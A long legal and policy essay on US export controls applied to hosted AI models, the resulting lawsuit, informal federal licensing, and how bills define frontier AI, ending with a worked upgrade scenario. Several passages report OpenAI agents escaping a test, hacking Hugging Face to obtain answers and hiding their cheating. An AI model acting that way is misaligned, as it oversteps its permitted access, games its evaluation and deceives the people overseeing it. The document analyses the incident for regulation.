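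A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review quotes the bureau's explanation that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The test is whether the foreign person learns the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay learns nothing about how the model works.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from the bill that Commerce does not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and the Senate might have voted differently. It is stronger because BIS reached the same conclusion in three opinions.

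Harvard Law Review also compares a hosted model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software converts it into object code, which people generally can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct something like the source from it. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Ohio a working copy of a program without making a deemed export. It would be strange if letting the same employee type questions into a program on a distant server counted as one.

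The comparison helps less with customers abroad, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States. Sending a copy of object code out of the country is still an export, so for a customer in Toronto, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point that it sent no copy.

Anthropic could also point out that the regulations do not cover software or technology that its owner has published. If answering questions released the model, offering Fable 5 to anyone in the world with an account might count as publishing it, and the regulations would no longer apply. The Harvard Law Review has called this exception plausible. Commerce would correctly reply that a company does not publish a program by selling the use of it, but Commerce would then have to explain why selling the use of a program releases it. Anthropic could not make this argument for Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations.

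### The case for treating access as an export

Commerce's best argument about release comes from distillation, in which a developer asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model can acquire many of the first one's abilities, even though its developer never saw the first model's weights. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copy its models in this way. If enough answers let someone rebuild much of the technology, Commerce can argue that sending those answers abroad transfers the technology too.

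Millions of a model's answers could together help someone build another model, but a single answer hardly could. A customer in Toronto who asks for a recipe gets nothing useful for that purpose. Distillation is therefore a better reason to restrict very heavy use, or accounts that seem to be collecting training data, than to restrict users by nationality. In Chatrie, what the police could have taken from the database counted against them, but BIS has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

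Commerce could also argue from the purpose of export controls, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign armed forces and intelligence services. A foreign agency that wants to break into a power grid may not care whether it has a model's weights if it can rent the model by the hour. This mattered less in 2009, because a customer who rented software over the internet still had to supply most of the expertise. Tech Policy Press observes that, under the government's logic, giving someone access to an AI capability is comparable to giving them controlled technical knowledge.

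The argument describes the danger well. It might succeed if courts still deferred to reasonable agency readings, much as functional equivalence succeeded for the car-leasing banks. A court that has to find the best reading will start with the word "release" and the definition of technology as information. An ability to do things on request does not easily fit either word. Commerce would have a stronger case if it controlled the weights or specified the kinds of answers it considered controlled technology.

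Commerce might have been able to use another method within its existing powers. Mayer Brown mentions 0Y521, a holding category in the export list that lets BIS control an item before working out a permanent classification. BIS could publish the technical parameters that cause concern, and every developer could check its models against them. BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export, but it would no longer be singling out one company by letter.

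### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said the order exceeded both the export statute and IEEPA. IEEPA does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that the model and its answers qualify. The export statute has no such limit, and Lutnick's letter relied on that statute, so this argument may matter only if the government changes its legal basis.

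Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this Legion's most consequential argument and calls the doctrine central to the tariff ruling. Several features of the order resemble those that troubled the Court in West Virginia. Commerce found a large power in an old text that it had read more narrowly for years, while a bill to grant that power was before Congress. The power could also be very broad, because if remote use is an export, Commerce could require a licence for foreign customers of almost any American software service it considered dangerous.

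The government could reply that it had restricted two products for less than three weeks. This would probably not help much, because courts look at how much power an agency claims, not only how much it has used. The EPA plan at issue in West Virginia v. EPA never took effect. A better reply is that the order concerned national security. But in February's tariff ruling, three justices were willing to apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, three were unwilling, and three did not need the doctrine to decide the case. Legion might therefore do better to concentrate on the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release", since an argument from ordinary meaning was enough for half of the majority in that ruling.

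Legion also faces a procedural obstacle. Loper Bright was based on the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people generally use to challenge federal agencies, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion can still argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a last-resort throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

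Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has come to light since. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, but an agency usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing. In a 2024 case about the No Fly List, the Supreme Court required the government to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct. Its promise not to put the plaintiff back on the list based on the information it then had was not enough. Lutnick's second letter would help Legion, because he wrote that he might adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. No court has yet decided whether answering a prompt is an export.

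### What officials told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS at the Commerce Department, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that this work was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

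Kessler also said that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not necessarily go through that review. This answer is fair for the regulation on military intelligence but less satisfactory for the section on emerging technologies, because the statute calls for several departments to help identify the technology. If Commerce skipped that step, it may have to defend the order under the military intelligence regulation alone, which is a poor basis for a worldwide ban.

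Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's framework.

### A voluntary framework or a licence?

The framework comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Under it, developers may give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who can use it early. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

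The disclaimer does not make Lutnick's letter unlawful, because it limits only how officials may read one section of the order, and Lutnick relied on a statute and a regulation. An executive order could not have created a licensing power, since only Congress can do that. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose licensing without a plausible statutory basis. The same administration did, however, depart from the disclaimer as a statement of policy when it imposed a licence requirement on two models ten days later.

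The government dealt with OpenAI less formally. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and described it as a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

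People with quite different politics concluded that this was licensing under another name. The Foundation for American Innovation is a group on the right that generally favours new technology. A contributor to its *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would become involuntary, and wrote on 26 June that events had proved this correct. By contrast, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the federal approach as self-regulation. It covers the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, also describe the accord's commitments as voluntary.

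The best way to tell a request from a requirement is to look at what happens to a company that refuses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The export order followed. OpenAI received its request two weeks later and agreed, and every other developer could tell from Kessler's answer to Bera what might follow a refusal. On this evidence the critics are largely right about the summer of 2026, although no developer has been under a known federal licence requirement since 30 June.

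American courts have dealt with official pressure of this kind before. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for the young, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the US Supreme Court treated the scheme as censorship because people do not lightly ignore such hints from officials. The Court applied the same principle in 2024 to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. Both cases were about free speech, so a developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, and might not succeed.

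An informal system also protects developers less than a licensing statute would. A company that applies for a licence can usually expect published criteria, a deadline, and a decision it can challenge. OpenAI received a request, which it could not have appealed without first refusing. Even a legally doubtful export order can be effective, because it applies at once and a court may take months to rule. Anthropic complied within hours with an order it considered wrong. Rasser and many others want Congress to replace the informal system with a statutory process.

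Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. Writing earlier for the Center for American Progress, Conner described frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. If the framework uses a similar definition, its threshold will move with each release, as the EU's capability standard does, and outsiders will have no published test for telling which improvement brings a new model under the framework.

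## Which features should mark frontier AI as a new activity

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export law against two AI models because Congress had never passed a statute on releasing such models. Several bills would now create one. Their sponsors have to show that frontier models need their own rules, then specify which models and which changes to them the rules cover.

### The case for a new category

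People who want a new category usually begin by arguing that some models can do damage that legislators and regulators did not consider when they made the existing rules, and that enforcement afterwards cannot undo this damage. If both claims are true, a developer should not be able to rely on the freedom the law gave to earlier software, and somebody should decide afresh whether to allow the activity.

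The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for the first claim. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from the test, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access. But OpenAI's staff had not intended the break-in, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case, the agents were tools that could not commit the offence themselves.

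The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, addresses the largest cases of this kind. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual did it. Either counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

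Defenders of existing law reply that AI does harm through its uses, which the law already governs. Fraud is illegal even when a chatbot writes the letter, and making a biological weapon is a crime no matter who helped. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want new rules for frontier developers, accept that many foreseeable misuses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

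That answer is convincing for fraud and defamation, but banning a harm does not settle who may have the means to cause it. Governments license explosives even though murder is already illegal. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about uses can also discourage people from adopting AI, because each user has to bear the cost of compliance. A hospital and a bank might both have to test the same model for the same fault, when its developer could have tested for it once.

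The second claim, about enforcement, is that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the precaution would save society $5 billion but save the developer only $0.5 billion, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. A developer that cared only about money would therefore not pay for it. When Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, it required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability, but it continued to license reactors.

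Most AI failures are much smaller than this, and a developer can often reverse them. In June, Anthropic switched off two models within hours. But a developer cannot recall published weights or instructions that an attacker has already copied. The second claim is therefore strong for mass casualties and published weights, but weak for everyday mistakes by a model running on its developer's own servers.

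Someone could accept both claims and still oppose a new regime because it would entrench the largest firms. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. A $20 million safety programme takes 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 40 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The objection is stronger against licensing than against disclosure, since a start-up can publish a report but may not survive a twenty-month wait like the one for Rolls-Royce's reactor. Legislators can exempt small firms, but an exempt firm may then build a dangerous model without review.

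Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for new rules does not depend on proving the first claim. They think the main value of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help officials and the public find out how large the risks are before clearly dangerous properties appear. That is a good argument for making developers report what they know, but it gives little support to a ban, which would need stronger evidence of harm.

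### Counting operations

If legislators want a separate category, they need a feature that marks it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) compares several. It describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on layers of proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. Companies may also start designing their products around the measure.

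In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to qualify, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

The supercomputer rule covered too much as hardware improved. A compute threshold for AI can have the same problem, as cheaper chips bring ordinary models above it, and can also miss dangerous models that better algorithms keep below it. California legislators tried a remedy for each problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. To include efficient models, the May version also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version dropped that test and excluded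 cheap models by covering only those whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

Training is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and an older model uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to write practice problems for it. The total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the operations used to write the problems count. A model that keeps learning from its users would raise a further difficulty, because its training would never end.

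Compute still has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold still works as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can break into a power company qualifies however cheaply its developer trained it. President Biden's 2023 order, which his successor revoked, used a definition of this kind. It covered models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to" do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. Covering models with safeguards matters because ten training examples can be enough to remove them.

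The Institute for Law & AI notes two drawbacks of capability thresholds. Testers generally can't evaluate a capability until the developer has trained the model, so the threshold comes too late to govern the training. Capability is also much harder to measure than computation. Testers may miss an ability because they gave the model too little time or the wrong tools.

The developer has the best access for testing but also the most to lose from a bad result. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from a week later that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. If a statute depended on the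 developer's own tests, a company could postpone its duties by testing less.

Legislators could borrow OpenAI's wording and have a statute apply once a developer *cannot rule out* a dangerous ability, so that poor testing would make the statute more likely to apply. American nuclear operators already follow a similar rule, since they need approval for any change that could create a new type of accident.

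### Watching how developers release it

Under the FRONTIER Act, a change in deployment determines when a model the Act already covers needs another review. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are publishing a model weight, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding a new feature.

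Deployment changes are easy to date, and outsiders can see many of them. The developer also knows about them in advance, while it can still change its plans. But on their own, these changes are weak evidence of danger, since a biology model with fifty users may need more attention than a spelling checker with a billion.

The definition also omits important changes that come from training alone. If a developer retrains a model to be much better at hacking and offers it on the same website with the same features, the developer has arguably not changed how it deploys the model. The Act requires a Commerce Department official to write detailed criteria within 180 days, but the official could not easily stretch criteria for changes in deployment to cover better training.

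The official would at least have clear authority to write the criteria, because the FRONTIER Act expressly asks for them. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with a case about energy standards, in which Congress had not expressly asked the Energy Department to define "small electric motor." The department defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, saying that anything above one horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court deferred to the department, but it would not have to today because the Supreme Court has since abandoned Chevron.

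Internal use is another weak point. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, so giving its own researchers a powerful new agent would not count as deployment. Large developers would have to explain in a safety framework how they decide on internal use, which partly addresses this.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide what the law covers by looking at the developer, for example at its annual spending on AI research or computing. American law has long treated banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change quickly. The approach would also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or sells a secret training method. Companies already record their spending in accounts that auditors know how to check.

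A spending test misses people and companies that do dangerous things while spending little. A small firm might download published weights and remove the safeguards, or a thief might steal a model that cost billions to develop. Because the test is based on a company's size, it applies to the whole company all year and cannot identify which of, say, thirty updates that year needs review. It can be used to determine who should be supervised, but another rule is needed to determine what counts as a new activity.

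Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a frontier model and, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because of the revenue requirement, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. Such a laboratory could exist, since Safe Superintelligence announced at its founding in 2024 that it would sell no product before superintelligence.

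| Marker | What it catches | What it misses | Who can measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs | Efficient models, and longer reasoning after training | The developer, with officials checking its records | Before training |
| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities, however the model gained them | Abilities that testers fail to find | The developer, or outside testers with access | After training, before release |
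| Deployment change | New users, new tools and published weights | Better training behind an unchanged product | The developer, and often the public | Before or at release |
| Developer's size or spending | Internal models and weak company security | Small firms, thieves and people who modify published weights | Auditors | Yearly |

The Institute for Law & AI also discusses a marker based on what regulators know. In American chemicals law, a substance is new if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. By analogy, a frontier model would be one that officials did not yet understand, and it would leave the category once they did. This marker closely matches the reason for having a category. But developers keep changing their models, while a listed chemical keeps the same formula, so officials would have to specify which version of a model they understood.

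### Where recent bills draw the line

The FRONTIER Act combines three of the markers, but the other two matter only if a company first meets the one for training compute. An entity is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how much it spends. A company with methods efficient enough to keep every model below that figure would never come under the Act, even if its models were highly capable.

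The Act would also make this hard to correct. Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the Act directs officials to account for better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Under a stricter 2025 bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

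Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill in July, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to throttle or shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to do so after a "covered incident". The Act would cover a system only if its development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing market price and the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology.

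Whether a model meets a threshold set in dollars depends on the price of chips. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 an hour and $69 million at $1. The same model could therefore fall outside the Act if prices halved, without becoming any safer. Under this bill, Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could consider capability and the availability of weights, so the bill could adapt faster than the FRONTIER Act.

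Its definition of an incident is harder to defend. It includes concealment from a monitoring system and loss of control, but excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore not seem to trigger the emergency power, even though the sponsors cited that incident. The government could reply that the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not one. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", and the company could rely on that phrase.

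Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would ban some systems permanently and pause others. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

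The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Models that translate, write software and solve competition mathematics arguably met that definition already. According to Stan, the introduced bill requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. It still matters which humans the drafters meant, because a model might outperform the average adult at most written work but not the best specialist in each field.

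The ban on "precursor" traits is much wider. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

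Existing systems would fail several of these tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive the people supervising them. A model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, and an ordinary coding assistant speeds up AI research to some extent. The sponsors would probably agree, since they said in a press release quoted by Reason that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

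Reason treats this breadth as a defect. The sponsors can answer that a warning sign is useful only if it appears before the disaster. A more serious problem is that if every leading model already has a forbidden trait, the bill's charter system would have few advanced systems left to cover. Uber's reading of California's self-driving law failed for a similar reason, because it left the state's testing rules with nothing to regulate. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, after which a model might qualify for a charter. But developers do not know how to remove the ability to deceive while keeping the ability to write fiction or negotiate. Because the bill also punishes reckless violations, a court concerned with fair warning would probably read the traits narrowly.

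Opponents of frontier development have also sued under existing law. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

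The California law covers unfair practices in any business, so in theory this approach needs no new category, but the judge would need one to write the injunction, which would have to specify which models the companies must stop developing. California courts have sometimes refused to apply this law when that would mean setting complex economic policy, and Megarry had the same worry about designing a system for telephone tapping. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting its resources to deal with the practice, so the nonprofits may find it easier to meet than to overcome the courts' reluctance to set economic policy.

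### One assistant, three upgrades

Suppose a developer has trained a coding assistant with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it to a hundred American companies. Their programmers read each suggestion before running it.

In March the developer trains the assistant further on old security flaws, using 2 × 10²⁴ operations. It now finds 60 per cent of the flaws in a test set, up from 5 per cent. In June the developer lets it run programs and connect to other computers without having to ask anyone first. In September the developer opens it to anyone in the world with an account. All three versions come from the same pre-training run.

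| Test | First calls it new | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an old statute | Never | It is still a computer program |
| Equivalent function (banks) | June | It carries out work that it used to suggest |
| Consent (website access) | June | It can enter other people's computers |
| Lost practical limits (police tracking) | September | Anyone can do at scale what once took scarce experts |
| Total output (air pollution) | September | Use multiplies |
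| Known and new accidents (nuclear plants) | March | Misuse is more likely to succeed, and June adds a new type of accident |
| Benefits against harms (UK radiation) | September | Attackers gain access as well as defenders |
| Extent of the change (aircraft) | June | The original review assumed that a programmer would check the output |
| Intended use (medical devices) | March | Only if the developer sells it for security work |
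| Autonomy (cars) | June | Nobody reviews its actions first |
| EU rule on new models | Never | The developer is the same, and another company would have added only 3 per cent |
| California's compute line | Never | The total is 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Access as an export | September | Foreign customers can use it |
| Capability threshold | March | The test score jumps |
| FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification" | June | Tool access is a new feature, but the Act applies only above 10²⁶ |
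| AI Kill Switch Act | Never | Training costs about $86 million at $2 a chip-hour |
| "Precursor" traits | Before March, or in March | It may already speed up AI research, and it then learns to find ways into computers |
| Developer's size | Never | The company has not changed |

Even where the answer is "never", the developer may still have duties. The assistant is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk from the start, so the developer must reassess the risks after each upgrade. The AI Kill Switch Act might also apply if Homeland Security counted the cost of experiments and failed runs as part of development.

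The order of the upgrades matters as much as their size. Suppose that before March, attackers among the customers' staff make ten attempts a month and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The March training makes success fifty times as likely, which raises the rate of successful attacks from about one every eight years to one every two months. The June tools make success four times as likely again, which raises the rate to two a month. The September release increases attempts to 10,000 a month, of which 2,000 succeed. A capability threshold takes effect in March but is not triggered by the September release, when nearly all the harm begins.

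Now suppose the developer releases the assistant to the public first, adds the tools second and does the security training last. The final product is the same as before, but successful attacks rise to 10 a month, then 40, then 2,000. A deployment test detects the first two changes and misses the third, which users see only as a routine update. A rule that relied on either marker alone could therefore miss the most harmful step. A developer would have to review the assistant after a large change in either marker, and consider ability, tools and users together each time.
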